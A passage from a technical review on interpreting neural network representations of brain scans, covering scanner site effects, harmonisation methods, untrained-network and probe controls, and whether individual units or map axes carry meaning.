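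Across the connections, the measurement shifts had a typical size of 0.041, compared with 0.030 to 0.038 for the effects of autism, depression and schizophrenia. The recruitment shifts were smaller on average, at 0.027 among healthy people and about 0.021 among patients, although the largest of them exceeded the effect of depression. Personal differences between the travelling men were larger than any of these, at 0.066. The direction in which the scanner recorded each image influenced the measurement shifts most, followed by the scanner's manufacturer.

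Yamashita and colleagues also made PCA maps of the connectivity data before and after the correction. On the uncorrected map, one hospital in Hiroshima stood clearly apart. After the team subtracted the measurement shifts, its participants moved close to everyone else, so the equipment had caused the gap. At another site, Showa University, the averages for autistic people and controls almost overlapped before the correction and were clearly separate after it. Subtracting the same shift from everyone at one site cannot change the distance between two groups there. The groups must have separated on the map because the first two PCA axes changed once scanner differences no longer dominated them. A site effect can therefore hide a difference between diagnoses as well as imitate one.

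The travelling-subject correction reduced measurement shifts by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the travelling-subject method, because the same nine men supplied the scans for estimating the shifts and for testing the correction. On independent data, the travelling-subject method improved predictions of depression, age and schizophrenia. ComBat gave the best results for depression and age but made schizophrenia prediction worse than no correction did.

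Both methods leave much of the scanner's effect in place. In *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort*, healthy people were scanned on both a Siemens and a Philips scanner, and the scanner accounted for 11.8% of the variance in functional connectivity. ComBat reduced the scanner's influence on group averages but not on individuals. The individual result is more relevant here because a map usually has one dot per person.

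Travelling studies are also expensive. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, notes that few people take part in them and recommends using existing public collections where possible. Nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 may also be a poor guide to how a scanner affects images of older or ill people. New sites will often have no travelling subjects. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used the travelling-subject correction on the data it analysed first, but used ComBat on the independent data for checking the result.

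### Colours and hold-outs for a claim about disease

Before reading a map as evidence about disease, an analyst should colour the same dots in turn by site, scanner model, batch, age, sex and head movement. Colouring by institution alone may not be enough, as the Peking clusters show. Even if the site colours look mixed, the analyst should still try to predict the site from the full representation, because two dimensions can leave out the direction in which sites differ.

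The next step is to colour the map by diagnosis one site at a time, using sites that scanned both patients and controls. If the two groups separate only when all the sites share a map, the site is the likelier explanation. The shuffling test should likewise shuffle diagnoses only among people from the same site. On ADHD-200, a rule that guesses each site's more common diagnosis is right 67% of the time, and an ordinary shuffle could make that look significant. Shuffling within sites keeps the number of patients at each site the same, so the rule scores 67% in every shuffle and its result is no longer significant.

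The analyst can also predict each person's diagnosis by a vote among their nearest neighbours, excluding anyone from the same site. A correct prediction then cannot come from a shared scanner, unless several sites use the same scanner model.

Finally, the test should include whole sites that contributed nothing to fine-tuning or to the probe. Holding out individual people is not enough, because the classifier will already have been trained on scans from the same scanners. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) trained probes on eight kinds of representation of structural scans from 17 public collections. The probes had to identify the MRI contrast, a far easier target than most diagnoses. Within a single collection, accuracy averaged 84% to 97%. When the probes were trained on the other collections and tested on a new one,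 accuracy fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight representations, and the best reached 72%.

3DINO, a network trained on many parts of the body, identified which collection a scan came from most accurately and also did best on new collections. Encoding the collection therefore doesn't fully explain why networks do worse on new ones, and site clusters on a map don't prove that a network has missed the content of the scans.

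For most of the other representations, the difference between the same two contrasts pointed in different directions in different collections. For example, switching contrast might raise one unit by 2 in the first collection and a different unit by 2 in the second. Shifting the collections so their averages coincide does not make these directions agree. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of removing the collection's influence on each of the eight representations, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved accuracy on new collections. Some of the directions they removed also carried information about the contrast. Patients with a disease could likewise form a clear group at every site, even though a rule learned at one site fails at the next.

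None of these checks can isolate the effect of disease if one site scanned all the patients and another scanned all the controls. Scanning the same volunteers at both sites would show how much of the difference comes from the scanners, but it would not separate the effects of recruitment from those of disease. Such a study needs new scans of patients and controls from the same site.

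## Did training produce the structure, or was it already in the scans?

Even if patients and controls form separate groups at every site, which rules out the scanner as the reason, the groups might not depend at all on what the network learned. If a disease shrinks some part of the brain enough, the unprocessed scans may already fall into two groups, and almost any network would preserve that separation. Researchers can check by repeating their test on an untrained version of the network, and then on the unprocessed scans.

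### Three explanations and two controls

Rahbar lists three reasons a probe might predict a property from a trained network's representation. The network may have been trained to pick out the property, its architecture may make the property available whatever the weights are, or the property may already be obvious in the scans.

Two controls help distinguish structure produced by training from structure already in the scans. The untrained control repeats the test on a network of the same design with random weights. The raw-input control uses no network and repeats the test directly on the scans or a simple summary of them.

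| Trained network | Untrained network | Raw scans | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Training made the property available |
| High | High | Low | The architecture makes it available without training |
| High | High | High | The scans show it plainly |
| High | Low | High | The scans show it plainly, random layers lose it, and training preserves it |

Random weights can't add information about a scan, but they can make existing information easier for a linear probe to use, which is how the second row can arise. Suppose two voxels follow the pattern that ComBat missed, with intensities of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in healthy people and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in patients. A linear probe on the voxels can't detect this pattern either. Now suppose one hidden unit computes the sum of the two intensities, another computes the negative of that sum, and both replace negative results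 with zero. Healthy people get activations of (2, 0) or (0, 2) and patients get (0, 0), so a linear probe can separate them. A large random layer will contain some units close to these two, and a probe can give them large weights.

Papers on brain-scan networks often omit one of the controls. For example, BrainLM's developers compared its clinical predictions with those of standard classifiers trained on connectivity, but Rahbar points out that they did not test an untrained BrainLM.

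### Useful features from random weights

Researchers working with photographs encountered this problem much earlier. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) starts from an experiment in which a network recognised 53% of the objects in a standard collection with random filters and only 54.2% with trained ones.

Saxe and colleagues explain the result mathematically for one simple design, in which a unit slides a small filter across a patch of the image, squares the response at each position and adds up the squares. They prove that, for almost any filter, the patch that activates the unit most strongly is very close to a pattern of regular stripes. The filter's strongest frequency sets the width of the stripes, and their exact position hardly affects the response. Even a unit with a random filter therefore detects stripes of one width anywhere in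 the patch, which is useful for recognising objects.

Saxe and colleagues also ran the equivalent of both controls on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on the raw pixels was right 28.2% of the time. The best network with random weights reached 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%, so about four-fifths of the improvement over raw pixels did not require training the network. They recommend reporting random-weight results to separate the contribution of the network's design from that of learning.

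Random weights can also preserve the distances a map depends on. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) prove in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that networks with weights drawn from a bell curve roughly preserve distances in the data. For example, if one very wide layer with such weights connects every input value to every unit and replaces negative sums with zero, inputs 30°, 60° and 90° apart come out about 28°, 52° and 71° apart. The angles shrink but keep their order, so each input keeps its nearest neighbours by cosine distance. If the raw scans form groups, an untrained network of this kind will probably preserve them.

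Giryes and colleagues described random networks as a universal way to separate classes, but *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) questions this. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that one random layer preserves a separation already present in the angles.

### A control for the probe

A probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learned rather than from structure in the network's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representations. They gave each distinct word a random tag, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can predict the random tags only by memorising which word has which tag.

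| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the small neural network memorises random tags almost as well as it learns real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags.

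*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random tags. If it records which word it stands for, it already contains most of what the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score.

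In a brain-scan study, the same site recurs across people, much as a word recurs across sentences. An analyst could give each site a random yes-or-no label and train the diagnosis probe to predict it. The probe's score on new people from the same sites would show how much it could gain from recognising the site. To find out whether training produced the site information, the analyst would also need to test an untrained network.

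### Site prediction without training

Rahbar applied both controls to structural scans from two collections made for autism research. The scans came from 546 people at six sites in ABIDE-I and 989 people at 15 sites in ABIDE-II. The main comparison used six of the ABIDE-II sites, none of which appear in ABIDE-I.

All three networks use the SwinUNETR design. Its first half, the encoder, turns a volume into features in five stages. One network was trained without labels on about 41,000 UK Biobank brain scans, another was trained on X-ray CT scans, and the third had random weights. Rahbar froze all three and averaged each stage's output over space to get one representation per person at each stage.

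For site, sex and diagnosis, the score starts from balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each category, averaged over the categories. With *K* categories, guessing gives 1/*K*, so the corrected score is

*d* = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*))

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. A balanced accuracy of 0.95 with six sites gives a score of 0.94, while 0.70 with two diagnoses gives only 0.40. For age, Rahbar used *R*², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

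The table shows the site scores on ABIDE-I, each averaged over 50 random splits of the people, with 70% used to train the probe and 30% to test it.

| Network | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on brain scans | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trained on CT scans | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

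At the deepest stage, the site score was 0.948 for the network trained on brain scans and 0.956 for the untrained one. No score for age, sex or diagnosis exceeded 0.41 at any depth. On ABIDE-II, the site scores were 0.87 for the trained network and 0.88 for the untrained one. Two other untrained designs also had site scores above 0.9 on ABIDE-I, averaged over three sets of random weights.

For the raw-input control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave the 1,728 intensities straight to the probe. The site score was 0.95, so a network isn't needed to predict site. The score doesn't show whether the shrunken scans or the networks predict site better, because it comes from a single division of 331 people, and the choice of division can shift a site score by 0.03 to 0.05.

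Each of the 1,728 cells covers about 14 mm, so the site must be detectable from very coarse properties of the image. Rahbar deliberately did little preprocessing, leaving the skull in place and not aligning the heads. Head position and overall brightness may therefore account for much of the score, and scans with more preprocessing could give a lower score.

Age follows a different pattern. From the shrunken scans, the probe explained only 7% of the variation in age. In a version of the experiment with finer voxels, it explained 36% to 43% from the middle depth of the networks, and the untrained network had the highest figure. The architecture therefore seems to make age information available without training. But the shrunken scan is a weak baseline for age, because its 14 mm cells blur most of the anatomy that changes with age. A low score from the shrunken scans is therefore weaker evidence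 than a high one.

An untrained network can lose information contained in functional scans. Rahbar trained probes on connectivity data from 534 people, both before and after passing the data through random layers.

| Input to the probe | Site | Age (*R*²) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| After one random layer | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| After five random layers | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

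Age could be easier to predict from a trained network than from an untrained one here simply because the trained network loses less of the age information already in the connectivity data. Someone who compared only the two networks would credit training with the difference. Only a comparison with the raw input would show that the trained network had made age harder to predict. Rahbar did not test a trained network on functional scans.

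### Thirty chances for training to help

A control is more convincing if it could also have shown a benefit from training. Rahbar therefore made 30 comparisons in ABIDE-I, testing each of the two trained networks against the untrained one on age, sex and diagnosis at all five network depths. Training counted as beneficial if the trained network led by at least 0.05.

In averages over 50 divisions of the data, a trained network scored higher than the untrained network in one comparison. The network trained on CT scans scored 0.153 for diagnosis at the second depth and the untrained network scored 0.094, but the ranges of the two scores overlapped widely. The untrained network scored higher by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

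On a single division of the data, training appeared to help, as trained networks scored higher than untrained ones in five comparisons. The largest gap was for diagnosis, where the network trained on brain scans scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. With 50 divisions instead of one, that gap shrank from 0.157 to 0.023.

Such gaps are easy to get by chance. Each test group had about 164 people, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.04. Correcting for guessing doubles this to about 0.08 when there are two categories. A lead of 0.05 in one of 30 comparisons is therefore weak evidence. A researcher who used one division and reported only the best result could easily claim a benefit that doesn't exist.

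The search was limited to two trained networks with the same design, only one of which had learned from brain scans. All the networks also predicted age, sex and diagnosis weakly, so Rahbar can't show that the comparison would have detected a real benefit. The site result doesn't have this weakness, because every network predicted site well.

The hints from ABIDE-II, where properties other than site were easier to predict, are mixed. At the middle depth, the best score for any of these properties was 0.55 for the network trained on brain scans and 0.49 for the untrained one, but at the deepest stage the untrained network scored higher, with 0.44 against 0.38.

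Other trained networks may do better. *BrainG3N* uses identical probes to compare its own network with BrainSegFounder, the brain-trained network in Rahbar's study. For predicting sex, the AUC was 0.967 for BrainG3N and 0.793 for BrainSegFounder. This suggests that Rahbar tested a fairly weak trained network, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the networks differ in design and the scans came from the collection on which BrainG3N had trained.

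### What removing the site directions costs

If the scans themselves reveal the site, better training data may not remove it, so Rahbar tried deleting it from the representations. The method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear site classifier, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, each representation *h* becomes

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

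where *h* · *u* measures how far *h* extends along *u*. For *h* = (3, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), that extent is 2.6, and the new representation is (1.44, −1.08), which extends 0 along *u*. At the deepest stage, this procedure cut the site score from 0.94 to 0.066. ComBat cut it to 0. Neither method significantly improved predictions of sex or diagnosis at sites left out of the probe's training.

The drawback appeared in segmentation, which means outlining brain structures. Rahbar attached a decoder to the frozen encoder, trained the decoder on scans from two sites and tested it on scans from four others. Agreement with reference outlines from an automatic program was measured by Dice overlap, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

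| Change to the encoder's output | Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions removed at all five stages | 0.18 |
| As many random directions removed | 0.83 |

Removing the site directions at the deepest stage alone made almost no difference. Removing them at every stage reduced the overlap most for deep brain structures. It fell from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus, but only from 0.83 to 0.65 for the cerebral cortex. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy.

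That is probably right, but the random control matches only the number of directions removed. If scans vary much more along site directions than along random ones, removing the site directions changes the decoder's input far more. Rahbar apparently did not retrain the decoder afterwards, so some anatomical information may have remained in a form the decoder could not use. Either way, an analyst who removes site directions before drawing a map risks also removing signs of disease.

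### Where training did help

Trained networks do sometimes outperform the untrained control. In *Open-fMIND*, Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026) compared three frozen copies of one network for functional scans: one trained on their open collection, one trained on UK Biobank, and one with random weights. On the Human Connectome Project, both trained copies predicted sex with an AUC of 0.945, against 0.877 for the random copy. Both also did better on autism diagnosis, but neither was clearly better than the random copy on ADHD diagnosis.

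Even the clear result for sex calls for caution, because the copy with random weights achieved about 85% of the trained network's gain over guessing. Beating random weights also doesn't show that a network was worth using. *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum* (2026) reports that a standard regression on functional connectivity predicted people's characteristics more accurately than any of the six published neural networks it tested.

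The largest test of this kind used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) compared 23 trained network configurations with copies that had random weights, using 34 data sets. They measured agreement with the true labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Training raised kappa by 0.162 for identifying sleep stages and 0.105 for clinical tasks, but only 0.029 for identifying imagined movements.

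The team then added simple measurements of the signal, such as its strength at each frequency, to both the trained and the random representations. This reduced the average benefit of training from 0.070 to 0.002. Training had therefore produced useful structure, but nearly all of its predictive value overlapped with measurements researchers could calculate without a network. An equivalent test for structural scans would add the volumes of brain regions to both representations.

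The effect of training can differ between targets, even for one network. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, compared the trained network REVE with a copy that had random weights. The trained version was better at detecting seizures, with an AUC of 0.793 against 0.691. The random copy was better at separating normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, where it scored 0.667 against 0.570. An advantage for the trained network on one target is therefore little evidence of an advantage on another.

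An analyst should test several random copies of a network and report the spread, because results can vary from copy to copy. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

### From probes to maps

Nearly all of these tests used probes, so they measured only prediction. A trained network could predict a diagnosis no better than its random copy and still place patients with that diagnosis closer together than the copy does. Researchers therefore need to repeat the controls using a measure of closeness.

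The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple example, comparing t-SNE maps of a network's representations of cat and car photographs before and after training. The untrained map looks mixed, while the trained one has two clumps. A dot's nearest neighbour has the same label 62% of the time on the untrained map and 78% on the trained one. The 62% suggests some grouping before training that the eye misses. Because the book counted neighbours on the maps rather than in the original representations, t-SNE may have affected both numbers.

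Looking at maps is a poor way to compare networks. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes an informal test with maps from four networks trained on handwritten digits, three with over 90% accuracy and one with about 70%. Only about half of the colleagues who looked at the maps picked out the worst network, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

An analyst should draw one map from the raw scans, one from the trained network and one from each of several untrained networks. All the maps should show the same people and use the same preprocessing, distance measure, perplexity and type of starting position. The network maps should all use the same layer.

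The comparison should be made in the original spaces. The analyst measures the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour vote in the raw scans, in each untrained representation and in the trained one, again excluding neighbours from the same person or site. These accuracies are easier to compare than average distances because they depend only on the order of the distances, not on their scale, which differs greatly between a raw scan and a list of 768 activations.

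Suppose the vote is right for 300 of 400 people in the trained space and for 280 in an untrained one. The difference of 20 comes from people for whom the vote is right in only one space. If it is right only in the trained space for 60 people and only in the untrained space for 40, the difference has a standard error of about √100, or 10. A difference of about two standard errors is only moderate evidence that training helped.

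The analyst can also use neighbour recall to compare the trained and untrained representations, rather than a representation and a map. If most of each person's nearest neighbours are the same in both, training has changed little. If few are the same but the neighbours' votes predict diagnosis equally accurately, training has rearranged people without bringing those with the same diagnosis closer together.

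If the network was trained first on unlabelled scans and then on diagnoses, comparing it with a network with random weights measures the combined effect of both stages. To isolate the effect of the first stage, the analyst should also train a copy with random starting weights on the diagnoses alone and compare it with the network that went through both stages.

A raw-data map like those of Plis and colleagues is not enough on its own to show that training produced the groups. If the raw map shows no groups and the trained map does, they may come from the training or from the architecture, which could, for instance, average away fine detail that differs between individuals. The 2014 network had no such averaging, and random layers of its kind tend to preserve distances, so a map of the untrained network would probably have resembled the raw one, but confirming this would require drawing it.

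As in the Huntington example, the raw scans may contain a difference that their map doesn't show, and a probe trained on the scans might find it. If the raw-data map shows groups, the network was not needed to produce them, though training may have made them tighter. To measure any tightening, the analyst would have to compare the neighbour votes in the raw scans, the untrained networks and the trained one.

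## Does a good map show that individual features mean anything?

Suppose a map passes every test so far, so that patients group together within each site, the map agrees with the representation behind it, and untrained networks don't produce the same groups. That would be good evidence for the closeness claim, but it would not show that any single unit stands for a property such as tissue loss, because what every unit stands for can change while all the distances between scans stay the same.

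### Four scans, rotated

Imagine a layer with two units. The first tracks tissue loss and the second tracks age, with 0 as the average for both. Four scans have representations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are the corners of a square. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees around its centre, the new activations are

new unit 1 = (loss − age) / √2

new unit 2 = (loss + age) / √2

| Scan | Tissue loss | Age | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
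|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart before and after the rotation, but each new unit mixes the two properties. The second new unit is high for scan A, which shows more tissue loss than average, and for scan B, which comes from an older person. A researcher who looked only at those two scans might label the unit "brain ageing".

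The same holds for any number of units. If *Q* is the table of numbers that carries out a rotation, then *Q*ᵀ*Q* leaves every list of activations unchanged, so

|*Qa* − *Qb*|² = (*a* − *b*)ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Q*(*a* − *b*) = |*a* − *b*|²

for any two representations *a* and *b*. A rotation around the origin also preserves cosine distances. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can therefore draw the same map from either version, given the same starting positions and random choices. Silhouette scores, neighbour recall and nearest-neighbour votes also stay the same, because they use only distances.

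The distances do not make the original axes better than the rotated ones, either. New unit 1 is high when someone has lost a lot of tissue for their age, which a doctor might find more useful than tissue loss alone.

### What maps and probes cannot detect

The argument depends on the type of change. If we multiply the first unit by 3, it still tracks tissue loss, but scans A and C move to (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The distance from B to A grows from 1.41 to 3.16, while the distance from B to D stays at 2, so D changes from the furthest scan from B to the nearest. A map can therefore change even when the features keep their meaning.

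Rescaling every unit to the same spread before measuring distances makes the map depend on the axes. In the stretched example, rescaling restores the square. But rotating the stretched shape by 45 degrees first gives both new units the same spread, so rescaling leaves the shape long and thin. The two maps differ, but that doesn't show which axes are meaningful.

A linear probe is insensitive to even more changes in the representation than a map is. As in the earlier sum-and-difference example, it can compensate for any invertible linear change *M* by switching its weights from *w* to (*M*ᵀ)⁻¹*w*. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the next layer of the network can compensate in the same way.

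| Change | Distances and map | Best predictions of a linear probe | What single units track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Same | Same | Same properties, in a new order |
| Rotation | Same | Same | Usually mixtures |
| Rescaling each unit separately | Usually different | Same | Same properties |
| Other invertible linear changes | Usually different | Same | Usually mixtures |

The third column assumes an unregularised probe, meaning one trained without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty on the squared weights, rescaling the units can affect the results, but rotation still can't. With a penalty on the absolute weights, rotation can affect them too. For example, a probe for tissue loss needs weights of 1 and 0 on the original units, which total 1, but 0.71 and 0.71 on the rotated units, which total 1.41. A probe with this penalty can suggest that a property is concentrated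 in a few units, but not that those units track only that property.

Ignoring all invertible linear changes creates another problem when there are few scans. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity measure that does so gives the same score to every representation with at least as many linearly independent units as there are scans. With 768 units and the 284 scans that Ergün and colleagues mapped, such a measure could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

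### Do random directions look as meaningful as units?

Early evidence suggested that single units had no special status. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that activated a unit most strongly, then did the same for random combinations of units. They used handwritten digits and, with the image classifier AlexNet, photographs. The two kinds of collection seemed equally coherent. For example, one random combination picked out digits with a rounded top stroke. The team concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, rather than individual units.

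This comparison relied on people looking at a few rows of images. If similar images lie close together in the representation, the images farthest along almost any direction will tend to have something in common. Random directions in such a representation can therefore look like meaningful features.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgement with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those regions with each concept's labelled regions using

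IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

where IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 100 and they share 20, the IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU, calculated over the whole collection, was above 0.04.

The team applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After a random rotation of the units, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer contained the same information, so a network that undid the rotation would give the same classifications. A map based on Euclidean distances would also have been unchanged, even though most of the concepts had lost their detectors.

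The count is better evidence than the rows of images, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in a second network too. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 threshold even in the best network, and that a unit's match with a concept does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) partly addresses the second objection by removing units. Removing single units affected particular classes more selectively than removing random directions did, but the effects on overall accuracy differed only slightly.

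The rotation test also compares units only with random directions, so it may miss directions that are easier to interpret. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe earlier experiments in which chosen combinations of units were, on average, easier to interpret than single units.

A network's axes can lose their meaning with little change in its accuracy. Bau and colleagues trained another AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. It had far fewer detectors than the ordinary networks, although its accuracy was similar, at 50.5% compared with about 50.0%. The researchers suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, which is a reason for caution with self-supervised brain-scan networks.

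### Replacing the labelled photographs

Bau and colleagues needed labelled pictures because calculating an IoU requires someone to mark where each concept appears. For brain tumours, doctors' outlines can serve as these labels. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied the method to three networks that outline tumours on brain slices. They found filters that marked the whole tumour or the swelling around it. The networks were trained to outline these same regions, so the matches are less surprising than a dog detector in a network trained to recognise places. They had no outlines for grey and white matter, so they identified a filter for those tissues by eye.

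Programs can outline healthy anatomy automatically. *RegionFM* (2026) uses two such programs, FreeSurfer and FastSurfer, which gave 95 region labels in one collection of scans and 110 in another. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (2026) lists region labels for about 66,700 scans, so a shortage of labelled scans need not be an obstacle.

Dogs can appear anywhere in a photograph, but once researchers align brain scans, the hippocampus is in nearly the same place in everyone. A unit that responds to that position could therefore match the hippocampus without detecting its anatomy. An analyst could check by comparing each person's activations with another person's region labels. If the IoU hardly falls, the unit is probably responding to position rather than anatomy.

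Outlines don't help when a disease leaves faint traces across the whole brain, or when the representation has one number per unit and no record of position. The analyst could instead use measurements of each person, such as age, severity, site and the volumes of brain regions. The analyst would count how many of these measurements closely follow a single unit in held-out people, then repeat the count after many random rotations. A clear drop would show that the units are better aligned with the measurements than random directions are. As with Broden, the test could only detect properties that somebody had thought to include.

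### Why some layers have special axes

A layer's axes can be special because the layer applies a fixed function to each unit separately. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which linear changes can be made before such a function and undone after it without affecting the result. For ReLU, they are reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number.

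In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether later layers could adapt to a rotation. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the sums in one layer just before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell substantially. When they rotated and froze several layers in turn, the loss in accuracy was similar to that from leaving those layers untrained.

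The axes therefore matter to the computation, but this does not show that they mean anything. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that the function applied to each unit can cause representations to line up with the axes. Any alignment could therefore come from the network's design rather than from the brain.

In some layers, there is less reason to expect features to line up with individual axes. Transformers, the design behind most language models and many newer image networks, pass a running list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. No function acts on that list one number at a time. The 768 numbers that summarise a scan in a transformer often come from this list, so there is particular reason to doubt that each one means something on its own.

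### When the data determine the axes

A basis is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless differences. The standard example is ICA, which Plis and colleagues compared with their single-layer network. It treats the observed numbers *x* as mixtures of hidden sources *s*:

*x* = *As*

where *A* is an unknown table of mixing weights. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, sets out conditions under which *x* alone determines the sources:

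- There are as many sources as observed numbers, and *A* is invertible.
- The mixing is linear, with no added noise.
- The sources vary and are statistically independent of one another.
- At most one source follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution.

Any two solutions with independent sources then differ only in the order, sign, scale and constant shift of the sources. The condition on bell curves is needed because two independent bell-shaped sources with equal spread form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

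Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a large study has equal numbers of people at each of the four scans' positions. Tissue loss and age are then uncorrelated but not independent, because everyone with unusual tissue loss has an average age. The rotated units are independent, since all four combinations of 0.71 and −0.71 are equally common. ICA would therefore return the rotated units, each of which mixes tissue loss with age. In real studies, tissue loss and age are usually correlated, which also violates the assumption.

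*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the ICA theorem to a network's representation. This works only if the representation is a linear mixture of the properties of interest. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that independence alone is generally not enough to identify the properties when the mixture is nonlinear.

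Training on labels can produce a linear mixture. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the scores behind the label probabilities are weighted sums of the hidden properties. They prove that if the network has enough units and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of the representation that affects its predictions is a linear mixture of those properties. The loss does not constrain the rest of the representation.

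Classification with *K* possible labels constrains at most *K* − 1 dimensions of the representation. For patients and controls, that is one dimension, the score that separates them. In a top layer of 100 units, like the one in the 2014 study, classification alone would leave the other 99 dimensions free, although pre-training and the network's design would still shape them.

Zhou and Klindt also prove a stronger result, in which each unit tracks exactly one property. It requires activations that are never negative, a preference for small activations, exactly as many units as properties, and more labels than properties. The properties must also satisfy assumptions about how they vary within each class. A network trained on two diagnoses could meet these conditions for only one property. Another approach is to assume that only a few properties are active in each input. Sparse autoencoders are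 based on this idea and rewrite a representation using a few active features at a time.

### What agreement between training runs adds

If the data determine the basis, networks that start from different random weights should learn the same features, apart from their order, sign and scale. If the features differ, the basis depends at least partly on chance during training. A single unit may still track the volume of the hippocampus, but the full set of axes would not be a natural description of the scans.

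The individual units of separately trained image networks match only partly. Brown and colleagues paired the units as closely as possible and found that the match hardly improved as the networks got wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of different networks line up better than they would after a random rotation. Both results can be true, because axes can line up better than that and still be far from perfectly aligned.

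Networks can also share the same geometry but use different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine small language models trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their average would. After a single rotation to align the two models, it worked almost as well as on the original. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If brain-scan networks behave similarly, two training runs could give nearly identical maps even if they had no meaningful units in common.

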